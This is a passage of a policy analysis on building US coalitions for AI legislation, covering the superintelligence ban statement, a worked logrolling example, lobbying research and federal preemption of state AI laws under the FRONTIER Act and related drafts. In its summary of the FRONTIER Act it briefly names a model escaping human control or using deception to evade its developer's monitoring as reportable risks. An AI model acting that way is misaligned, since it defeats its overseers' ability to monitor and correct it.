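### One simple demand

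A single demand avoids a long negotiation, and the public can remember it. The Future of Life Institute took this approach in its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025. The signers want a ban on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the work.

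Prince Harry, Bannon, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were among the first signers (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). More than 50,000 people signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

A signer who wrote about the Statement in Asia Times stressed that it called for a ban, unlike the 2023 open letter, which proposed a temporary pause. But the ban would end if its two conditions were met, and neither is specific enough to put in a statute. Congress would have to define superintelligence, name the scientists whose agreement counts, and decide whether to measure public support by a poll, a referendum or its own vote. The Statement attracted signers partly because it left these choices open.

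The Statement did help set the agenda. The Declaration repeated its demand almost unchanged, and in September 2026 Sanders and Casar put the idea of a ban into a bill. They had to add a definition, a federal agency and a pause on advanced work, and each addition gave some of the Statement's signers a reason to hesitate.

Irreplaceable has modelled its campaign on the best-known precedent, the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was short enough to print on a ballot. In autumn 1982, voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that held a statewide vote.

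Congress was harder to win over. The House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. In May 1983 it passed one by 278 to 149, after adding a condition that the freeze would lapse if the two countries did not go on to reduce their arsenals. The resolution would not have bound the president. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile, with the support of many members who had just voted for the freeze. The Senate rejected a freeze in October.

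Ronald Reagan, who opposed the nuclear freeze, won 49 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported it. The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted a freeze. Supporters credit the campaign with pushing Reagan towards the arms talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but historians still argue about how much it contributed.

The MX vote is the part of this story most useful to AI organisers. Legislators could satisfy freeze supporters with a vote that committed them to nothing, then fund the missile. A senator could likewise endorse a ban on superintelligence and still oppose audits, funding for inspectors, or any bill with penalties. Organisers with a simple demand should choose a second, concrete vote from the start and judge legislators by it.

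### Trading votes: a worked example

The other two forms depend on logrolling. Some invented numbers show why trading support can work.

Suppose the Senate contains three blocs of 25 senators. The children's bloc wants limits on chatbots for minors, the safety bloc wants audits of frontier models, and the performers' bloc wants protection for voices and likenesses. Senators in each bloc value their own provision at +5 and each of the other two at −1. The remaining 25 senators are opponents who value every provision at −1. Senators vote for a bill if its total value to them is above zero.

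If the Senate votes on the provisions separately and senators don't trade votes, each provision gets 25 votes and fails. A single bill containing all three is worth 5 − 1 − 1 = +3 to every senator in the three blocs and −3 to each opponent, so it gets 75 votes. That is enough for cloture and for the Senate's part of a veto override.

Suppose negotiators add a clause that preempts state AI laws to win over the opponents. The clause is worth +4 to the opponents. It is worth −4 to the children's and safety blocs, because they rely on state laws, but only −1 to the performers' bloc, because it is about to get a federal right of its own.

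| Senators | Value of the bundle | Value with the preemption clause |
|---|---|---|
| Children's bloc (25) | +3 | −1 |
| Safety bloc (25) | +3 | −1 |
| Performers' bloc (25) | +3 | +2 |
| Opponents (25) | −3 | +1 |
| Votes in favour | 75 | 50 |

The bill now gets 50 votes and fails to reach cloture. Half of those votes come from the original opponents, while two of the three blocs that built the bill vote against it. Weakening the clause would not help if every senator's support for or opposition to it weakened in proportion. The opponents would vote for the bill only if the clause kept more than three-quarters of its strength, and the children's and safety blocs would stay only if it kept less.

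As a standalone floor amendment, the clause would win just 25 votes. It is dangerous because negotiators can write it into the bill before the Senate votes, and each bloc must then accept the whole bill or lose its own provision. Cruz's offer to Blackburn in June 2025 relied on a similar calculation, since exemptions for children and performers were meant to make the rest of the moratorium tolerable to her.

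Opponents can also break up the bundle without a preemption clause. If one moves to delete the chatbot provision, the safety and performers' blocs each gain a point by agreeing, and the motion passes 75–25. The same is true of the other two provisions. The trade therefore holds only if senators promise to vote against amendments they would otherwise support. House leaders can bring a bill to the floor under a rule that forbids amendments, but senators usually have more chances to offer them.

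The example assumes that senators know each other's preferences, that the values simply add up, and that nobody votes on party loyalty or minds who else supports the bill. It also assumes that a bill's length is no disadvantage, although a long bill may go to eight committees, as the Obernolte–Trahan draft was at risk of doing.

Opponents of omnibus bills have a stronger complaint, that logrolling can pass provisions that each do more harm than good by the senators' own reckoning. If each −1 in the example becomes −2, every bloc still gains a point from the bundle (5 − 2 − 2 = +1), so the bill still gets 75 votes. But each provision now gives its own bloc 125 points of benefit and does 150 points of harm to the other 75 senators. A large majority for a bundle therefore doesn't prove that its parts are worth having, and a coalition should be ready to defend each one separately.

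### Blackburn's omnibus and its "4 Cs"

Senator Blackburn, whose withdrawal sank the 2025 compromise, has since written the most ambitious AI omnibus, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She released a discussion draft in March 2026. In April, she presented it in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (Blackburn, 2026) as a bill for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", or the "4 Cs".

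- Children: a ban on companion chatbots for minors, a duty of care, and her Kids Online Safety Act.
- Creators: her NO FAKES Act, and a right to sue companies that train AI on people's data or copyrighted work without explicit consent.
- Conservatives: regular tests of high-risk AI systems for bias, including political bias, and a permanent version of Trump's order against "woke AI" in government.
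- Communities: a duty on data centre operators to pay for all the energy and water infrastructure they need.

Blackburn's list of backers shows logrolling. It includes the recording and film industries' trade associations and Nashville's songwriters. Maurine Molak, a co-founder of ParentsSOS, joined after the death of her 16-year-old son David, who had been relentlessly bullied online. Mike Davis of the Article III Project supports the draft, and so do ARI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network, three groups Blackburn describes as being for "responsible AI innovation".

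It is less clear what the safety groups gained. Blackburn's article has no item on testing frontier models for dangerous abilities or on loss of control. Those groups may value the duty of care, or may want to take part in the negotiation. But a group that endorses a bundle without a provision of its own has little leverage later.

The 4 Cs leave out workers, and Blackburn names no union among the backers. The title and the "woke AI" provision are plainly meant to appeal to the president, whose signature the bill would need. They probably reduce support among Democrats, who will have a majority in the new Senate. In the terms of the worked example, Blackburn has sought the president's support with provisions that some of the senators she needs would count as a loss.

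The Senate Judiciary Committee has approved two parts of the omnibus, the GUARD Act and the NO FAKES Act, as separate bills. This helps parents and performers but weakens the omnibus, because groups whose provisions are already advancing have less reason to support anyone else's.

### Separate bills and mutual support

Instead of drafting an omnibus, groups can keep their own bills and lobby for each other's. Each bill then goes to a committee that understands it. Broad legislation can stall while a narrow bill gets floor time. In September 2026, for example, House leaders planned a vote on protecting household electricity bills from the cost of data centres while Speaker Johnson was warning against rushing to regulate AI.

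The unions' letter on AI and work, which three safety groups signed, is the nearest thing to mutual support so far. The support will become mutual if the AFL-CIO or the teachers' union sends its own lobbyists to argue for audits of frontier models.

This arrangement is weak because the votes happen at different times. Suppose the three blocs in the example promise to vote for each other's bills, and the chatbot bill comes first. It passes with 75 votes. The children's bloc now has its +5 and would lose a point for each remaining bill that passes. If it breaks its promise, the audit bill and the performers' bill get 50 votes each and fail. The children's bloc ends with +5 instead of +3, while the other two end with −1 each.

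A coalition can reduce this risk by starting with the bill of a group that will need its partners again, such as a union that lobbies every Congress. A small group with a single aim is a poor choice, however sympathetic its cause, because it may shut down once it wins. Sponsors can also delay some bills so that several get a vote in the same week. This is slower but leaves less time for anyone to drop out.

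| Form | What the groups must settle first | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | General wording | Signers go on lobbying only for their own bills |
| One simple demand | A sentence and a concrete vote to follow it | Legislators endorse the demand, then vote the other way on money or penalties |
| Omnibus bill | The whole text, including its effect on state law | One partner's provision advances alone, or negotiators offer a partner a private exemption |
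| Separate bills with mutual support | The order of the bills and what each group owes | A group stops lobbying after its own bill passes |

### What research on lobbying coalitions has found

Political scientists have found that unlike allies mostly do help a bill, with conditions. The most relevant study concerns congressional committees, where most bills die. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Geoff Lorenz of the University of Nebraska–Lincoln summarises his analysis of more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. He recorded which organisations publicly supported or opposed each bill and whether a committee took it up.

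Bills did better when their supporters came from many different industries and causes (Lorenz calls this "interest diversity"). Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things being equal. Campaign contributions from the interests on each side had no detectable effect on whether a committee acted.

Lorenz argues that committee chairs have little time and want to spend it on bills that can advance. Support from unlike groups is a sign to a chair that a bill will appeal to legislators from many kinds of district. The effect was stronger in periods of divided government. In one of those periods, the Congress of 2007–2008, Democrats controlled both chambers under a Republican president, as they will from January 2027.

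These are correlations, and organisations may prefer to endorse bills that already look likely to advance. Committee action is also a long way from enactment. Still, the finding about size suggests that a dozen organisations a committee chair would never expect to see together may help a bill more than a long list of signatures.

Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, followed 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diverse coalitions got more of what they wanted than uniform ones on issues that drew a lot of attention from lobbyists, but less on obscure issues. Junk reasons that policymakers fear a backlash more when many groups are watching, and that outside pressure also encourages unlike partners to cooperate.

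AI safety was a prominent issue in the autumn of 2026, but few people outside the field will follow most of the decisions that make a frontier rule strong or weak, such as how often auditors visit or which fine-tuned models count towards a threshold. Nobody has shown that Junk's result carries over to Congress, but if it does, the whole coalition should appear at hearings and before floor votes, while a few specialists whom the others trust negotiate the technical clauses.

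After a law passes, agencies write the detailed rules, so a coalition's work continues. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments that organisations co-signed on nearly 350 rules federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, but did not favour coalitions merely for being bipartisan. Pairing a famous progressive with a famous conservative may therefore impress reporters more than officials. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would set the minimum requirements for safety plans, so the coalition would need to stay together for that stage too.

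*Strange Bedfellows* (2017), by the political scientist Robin Phinney, describes how advocates for low-income people made up for their lack of resources before the 1996 welfare reform by working with diverse partners, including rich or unlikely ones. The partners pooled different kinds of resources and collaborated on some issues but not others.

One such issue was the family cap, a proposal to deny extra benefits for children born to mothers already on welfare. Anti-abortion groups feared it would encourage abortions, and liberal groups feared it would make children poorer. The Senate took a mandatory cap out of its bill in 1995, and the final law left the decision to the states. Congress still passed a welfare law that many of the liberal groups had opposed. Like the alliance that defeated the AI moratorium, this one won on a single provision without changing the direction of the whole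 bill.

Policy often stays the same for years despite lobbying. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008), the largest study of lobbying in Washington, followed 98 issues drawn at random from those lobbyists were working on, to avoid covering only famous fights. It draws on interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002. Policy had not changed on 68 of the issues after two years, or on 58 after four. When it did change, the change was usually large, with 27 issues seeing significant change within four years and 13 seeing modest change.

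The number of advocates on a side was almost unrelated to success, which fits Lorenz's finding about size. On 22 of the 98 issues, rival groups of advocates wanted different changes and worked against each other, while defenders of the existing policy almost always formed a single side. AI safety advocates who want audits and those who want a halt could easily end up working against each other in the same way.

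In these results, business and labour were on opposite sides of eleven issues, and business won nine. On another sixteen, business alone faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, and it won nine and lost seven. The numbers are small, and the issues may have differed in other ways. But a union leader who doubts the value of working with parents and consumer groups might find the comparison persuasive.

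### The enemies a bundle attracts

Critics of an omnibus approach argue that each new provision adds more opponents than supporters. A frontier AI bill affects a few companies, but if its sponsors add limits on workplace surveillance, every large employer that monitors staff has a reason to lobby against it. A right to sue over training data would add universities and small developers to the opposition. The parents and unions who gain a provision may already have mildly favoured the bill.

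Some evidence supports the idea that a bigger coalition provokes a bigger opposition. Baumgartner and colleagues found that well-resourced efforts to change policy tended to face well-resourced opposition, with a correlation of 0.44 between the two sides' resources on issues where policy stayed the same. This does not prove that bigger coalitions cause bigger opposition, because groups also assemble large coalitions when they already face strong opponents. AI companies were lobbying on frontier rules long before anyone proposed combining those rules with anything else.

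The objection can be put more precisely using "net" diversity, which Lorenz's dissertation, *Prioritized Interests* (2017), measured by subtracting the variety of a bill's opponents from the variety of its supporters. Opposition from five AI companies and their trade association is loud, but it comes from a single industry. If the bill gains a workplace provision, banks, hospitals and retailers may join the opposition. The provision would then have added one constituency to the supporters but several industries to the opponents.

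A coalition should judge each provision by who would start lobbying against the bill because of it. Requiring frontier developers to assess the risks that their chatbots pose to children would mostly annoy companies that already oppose the bill. So would requiring developers to disclose their training data, if that duty used the same spending threshold as the safety rules. Unions have good reasons to want limits on surveillance by employers, but those limits would lead employers to lobby against the bill. They belong in a separate bill, which safety groups could promise to support.

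Coalitions can also make enemies of political parties. *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (Grossmann 2025) is an interview in which the political scientist Jesse Crosson describes how American interest groups have sorted themselves into partisan teams since the 1990s. Groups show loyalty to their party by taking positions outside their own subject, which can keep them from cooperating with the other party. Crosson has heard of party leaders threatening to neglect a group's main issue if it keeps working with the other side. He finds that cross-party coalitions are harder to build than they used to be, but at least as effective once built.

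This is a serious objection to an omnibus that includes the PRO Act or an order against "woke AI". To endorse the bill, a church or a conservative family group would have to accept a position that its members associate with the other party. Mutual support between separate bills requires less of the group, which can back the frontier rule publicly, stay quiet about the labour bill, and explain both choices to its members.

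In the worked example, the three-part bundle survives as long as each bloc's dislike of each of the other two provisions stays below 2.5 points. At 3 points, every senator in the three blocs is worse off with the bundle (5 − 3 − 3 = −1), and the bill loses all 75 of its votes. No organiser can measure a senator's preferences this exactly, but a partner that repeatedly asks to have its logo removed from the press release is probably close to the limit.

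Whatever provisions a coalition chooses, White House opposition will make its bill harder to pass. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that advocates of change had a 24% chance of at least some success within two years when the administration was not defending the existing policy, and 6% when it was. Of the 18 issues on which the administration defended existing policy, one saw significant change within two years and three within four years. One of those three changed after a new president reversed the previous one's position. Because Trump opposes new rules, a coalition writing a bill for 2027 should assume it may need the same text and partners in 2029.

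## Agreeing on whether federal law should override state law

In the worked example, a clause overriding state AI laws cut a bill's support from 75 votes to 50. Negotiators in Washington have had the same trouble with real clauses since December 2025, because the groups in the coalition value state laws very differently.

Safety advocates mainly rely on three state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires outside audits. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that a federal law could replace these three and improve on them. Companies can satisfy California's law with a document with very little substance, as Bullock thinks Elon Musk's xAI has done. The Illinois law gives officials no explicit power to write detailed rules for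 auditors, whom the AI companies choose and pay, so auditors may compete to be the least troublesome. The Commerce Department has long experience writing and enforcing technical rules. Bullock also wants the federal government to start building expertise now, because he expects that only it could handle a real emergency.

No one is offering parents, unions and artists a comparable federal replacement for state law. A federal audit of how Anthropic guards against biological weapons would not help a family that relies on New York's ban on unsafe chatbot features. States' rights conservatives object to moving power to Washington, though some would make an exception. At a Washington panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, favored leaving catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the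 states (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Bullock calls the possible bargain "one-to-one preemption". States would give up their laws on catastrophic-risk audits, transparency and incident reports, and Congress would impose strong federal duties covering exactly those subjects. Bullock predicted that most safety advocates and many other opponents of preemption would support such a bill or stay neutral.

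### Industry's case and the reply

A company that operates in every state would rather follow one rule than fifty. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, told the panel that legal requirements can conflict. Some online-safety laws, for example, require services to check users' ages but restrict the collection or storage of the personal information they would use to do so. Schruers also feared that states would define AI products differently, and that smaller firms might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult.

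CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that Wagener attributes to faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). So 93% of the estimated saving depends on how much state laws slow businesses down and how much AI would otherwise raise their output, and CCIA supplied its own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

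Even if the assumptions are right, the estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use to a negotiator considering a clause limited to frontier safety. New York's requirement that OpenAI report a theft of its model, for example, is unlikely to affect whether a hospital buys an AI system.

Opponents of preemption reply that the fifty conflicting rulebooks do not exist. CCIA's own analysis found that states enacted 131 of the 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, or about 12%. In a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote that the few regulatory bills to pass were "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting". This is largely true for frontier developers, since Bullock finds the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois substantially identical. Schruers's best example of a conflict came from laws on age checks, which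 a frontier bill would not cover.

Industry has a stronger argument about the future. Illinois has already added an audit requirement that the other two states lack. If twenty states each licensed their own auditors, a developer could face twenty inspections of the same model, possibly none as good as one well-run federal inspection.

At the same panel, Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, proposed avoiding the dispute by having Congress match the strongest state protections and leaving courts to settle direct clashes under ordinary conflict preemption. Under that doctrine, federal law overrides a state law when a company cannot obey both or when the state law obstructs the federal one. Schruers said that "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim was a harmonised national approach. The two positions could be reconciled if a federal law were strong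 enough that few states wanted to go further, but companies would have to accept that law before they knew whether states would stop passing stricter ones.

### Overriding state law without Congress

President Trump started with the easiest route, Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband money left over once networks are paid for. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes both measures.

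An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Butler pointed out, but a state may change its law to avoid a fight. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change.

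The Federal Trade Commission joined the effort on 1 July by voting 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. The commission's theory is that federal law already overrides a statute like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. By the end of November, neither the task force nor the commission's theory appeared to have produced a court ruling.

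On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Schruers welcomed the framework's emphasis on American leadership in AI, while EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The framework had no legal force, so its supporters still needed a bill and partners to help pass it.

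Supporters of preemption sought support from parents and performers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 June that the White House and its allies in Congress were working on a package that would combine preemption with the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and age checks. A spokesperson for Senator Blackburn said the package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". It resembled the compromise of June 2025, but offered federal laws for children and performers instead of exemptions. Safety advocates and most unions would have lost state laws and gained nothing, because none of the three bills would bind a frontier developer on safety and none was a union demand.

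### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the rival draft on 4 June. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan agreed to work on a bill after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities. In a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the two argued that a policy would last only if it was "written by both parties".

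eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that Section 121 of the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Laws of general application would have remained enforceable. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, saw the limits on scope and time as a compromise between broader and gentler rival bills.

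The dispute was over what "specifically regulating the development" means. The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training it, testing it and deciding whether it is safe to release. Some commentators argued that the draft would therefore override only the three state frontier laws and similar laws. Bullock doubted that a court would agree, since no existing preemption statute uses the phrase and judges would have no precedent to follow. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) cites a California law on training data that the draft would override. Artists would then lose a source of evidence about how companies use their work, in exchange for audits that have nothing to do with them.

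The freeze would have lasted three years. Under the draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the section creating the federal audit system would also have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it, so states would have regained their powers at about the time federal audits ended. The shared deadline might have brought both sides back to negotiate, but it would also have given companies three years to make sure Congress did nothing. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

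Two letters followed within two weeks. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. The signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Some of the pressure came from Trahan's own state, Massachusetts, where legislators feared for the state's data-privacy protections.

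The second letter, on 18 June, came from more than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU, Public Citizen, the Consumer Federation of America and the Young People's Alliance. In Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), Colin McGlynn, an adviser to the organisers, said the bill would stop the state laws that protect people from deepfakes and from chatbots that push minors towards suicide. His claim went further than the bill's text, since a law that punishes someone for posting a fake image does not regulate how a company develops a model. The lawmakers had the better argument, because a company could have used an untested phrase to tie up almost any AI law in litigation, whatever the sponsors intended.

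The draft also failed to win over the safety advocates it was designed for. Bullock thought its federal duties were the best yet proposed, but that its preemption of state law was bad enough to make the draft "net-negative as written".

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors rewrote the safety parts in seven weeks and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill went to the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee.

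Besides safety plans, annual audits and licensed verifiers, the bill sets reporting duties that build up as a developer gets bigger:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. It must report a critical safety incident to the new Commerce Department official within 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell law enforcement.
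- A large developer must also register with the government. Every three months, unless it agrees another schedule, it must summarise the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.
- A very large developer's verifier must also report on its safeguards at least every six months.

The U.S. House bill text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model and a model using deception to evade its developer's monitoring.

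The bill partly answers Bullock's worry about auditors who are too close to developers. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But only the verifiers need a licence, so a large developer below the top tier could still look for a lenient auditor. Verifiers would also apply a generous standard, under which risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could argue that a lot of risk is acceptable.

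#### The power to suspend a model

The Commerce Secretary's emergency power would cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release. The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order normally lapses within 45 days.

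A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding each time. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order covers later versions of the model and models trained substantially on its outputs. Anyone who wilfully violates it could go to prison for up to ten years.

Section 8 would also benefit companies, because it would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock describes the decision as improvised, possibly on shaky legal authority, and made without due process for Anthropic.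 A company that fears another such order has a reason to want this bill even if it overrides little state law.

#### Section 9

Section 9(b) of the bill would come close to capping state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the section is aimed at closely related state safety laws and names the three in California, New York and Illinois.

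Four savings clauses follow. States could still:

- enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
- regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, provided they impose no duties on developers over building, testing or releasing models;
- pass laws specifically to protect minors from harms that arise from using AI;
- set rules for their own governments' purchase and use of AI.

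Parents would therefore keep California's Adam's Law and New York's chatbot law. State limits on automated management would survive because they regulate employers. A law requiring companies to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data would probably survive too, because it doesn't address catastrophic risk. The laws that would be overridden were the safety advocates' own, so they could decide for themselves whether the federal duties were worth the loss. Under the June draft and the White House package, some groups would have made concessions for benefits that went to others.

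The reactions match much of Bullock's prediction. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause, endorsed the new bill once that clause was narrower (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*). Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode called it a step in the right direction but said important issues remained. The Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative group that had campaigned against preemption, praised its "targeted, risk-based approach".

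These last three comments come from *What They're Saying*, a set of friendly quotations selected by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill. It includes none from unions, artists' organisations, bereaved parents' groups or CCIA. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less enthusiastic, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. So the narrow clause removed most of the damage to other groups, but did not make them supporters.

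### Trahan's floor and Obernolte's position

On 19 November, after Democrats won the House and Senate, Trahan released a new summary that changes Section 9(b) to floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws stand. Trahan has not released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

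Obernolte has not accepted the change. He supported the 2025 moratorium, and in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* he presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. A federal floor would not provide that uniformity, because developers would still have to check what the strictest state requires. From Obernolte's point of view, he accepted audits, incident reports and a power to shut models down in return for uniformity, and Trahan has kept those provisions but dropped the uniformity.

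Trahan has her own reasons to support a floor. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats in January, so her bill will no longer need Republican votes there. Axios reported in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI framework instead of the bipartisan deal. A floor makes Trahan's bill easier for the party to adopt, but the bill still needs Republican votes in the Senate and the support of a president who wants a minimal standard. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the July version, defended it as a bill "that can actually pass this Congress".

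Safety advocates face the hardest choice if Republican senators insist on restoring the ceiling. They could accept it and get federal audits, and unions and parents would lose almost no existing law. Those groups may still object, because once Congress has accepted the clause for frontier safety, it could easily copy it into a law on employment or chatbots. A promise to oppose any widening of the clause, even if that meant losing the bill, would matter more to a union than assurances about the current text.

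### One state law, five versions

A hypothetical state law, the Model Audit Act, covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every three months and before each release, an outside auditor must examine how the company manages catastrophic risks. Before each release, the auditor must also test whether the company's chatbot encourages self-harm in users under 18.

| Federal measure | Audits of catastrophic risk | Tests to protect minors |
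|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | Survive unless a court strikes them down, but the state may lose broadband money | Same |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Survive, since it is only a proposal; a statute based on it would probably end them | Survive for now; the outcome would depend on the statute's exemptions |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Pre-release audits barred for three years; audits of released models might survive | Probably barred for three years, because testing before release counts as development |
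| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Barred with no end date | Survive as a law to protect minors |
| Trahan's summary (November 2026) | Survive if they count as "more protective" | Survive |

The June draft would have treated some audits differently from others because it exempted activities after deployment, in wording that Bullock found opaque. The state would have had to argue that a quarterly check on a model already in use did not regulate the model's development.

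Under the July bill, the state probably could not save its audit law by arguing that the law was already in force and so imposed no "new" obligations. The clause forbids states to enforce such laws as well as to adopt them, and the sponsors' summary lists existing statutes as targets. The state would also benefit from putting the tests for minors in a separate act, so that a lawsuit over the audits could not delay them.

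The November version seems easy to apply if the laws differ only in audit frequency, since quarterly audits are more frequent than annual ones. It is harder to apply if the state also lets a developer hire an auditor in which it owns shares, which the federal bill forbids. The state law would be stricter about timing but weaker about independence. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, the state might lose its quarterly audits because of a badly drafted sentence about shareholdings.

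### Checking a preemption clause

A negotiator reading any of these clauses should first check whether each power it takes from the states is matched by a federal duty on the same companies. The July bill fails this test in two places. It requires incident reports only from frontier developers but bars states from requiring them of anyone who builds an AI model of any size. Under its revenue test, a company that had spent $3 billion training a model but had not yet sold anything would fall below the $50 million line, unless its affiliates earned more. That company would need no safety plan or audit, and no state could require either. The simplest fix is to let Section 9 protect a company from state law only on subjects where the bill binds that company.

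Negotiating how long preemption lasts includes deciding when it starts. The July bill's preemption clause has no delay, so states would lose their powers on enactment, while the requirements for safety plans and annual audits would start up to a year later. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier only after the Commerce Department had licensed one. If an unsympathetic official never did, the duty would never begin and states would still be unable to act. AVERI, an auditing institute that otherwise praised the bill, asked for state laws to remain until their federal replacements are ready. A negotiator could also ask for the clause to expire whenever the federal duty does, in case a later Congress or official lets that duty lapse.

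Conditions in an exemption can limit the protection it gives state law. The July clause on the use of AI protects a state law only if that law imposes no duties on developers over building, testing or releasing models. OpenAI both develops its models and runs ChatGPT, so a state consumer-protection law that required it to test ChatGPT before release might lose the exemption. The clause on minors has no such condition. All four exemptions begin "Nothing in this section", which leaves a company free to argue that another part of the act overrides state law by implication. "Nothing in this Act" would be safer.

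If federal law sets a floor, someone has to decide which state laws are "more protective". If a federal official decides, the answer may change with the president. California needs a federal waiver for its own car-emission rules, and the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew one under Trump in 2019 and restored it under Biden in 2022. Courts are steadier but slow, and different judges may disagree. Congress can reduce the discretion of both by defining the term, as federal health-privacy rules do when they list what makes a state law "more stringent". For AI, the definition could compare laws one requirement at a time and count more frequent audits, shorter reporting deadlines and wider coverage as more protective. Congress should also specify whether a state law applies while it is being disputed. If it stays in force until a court rules against it, a company has to prove its case before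 it can stop complying.

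## Settling conflicts over bans, liability, China and jobs

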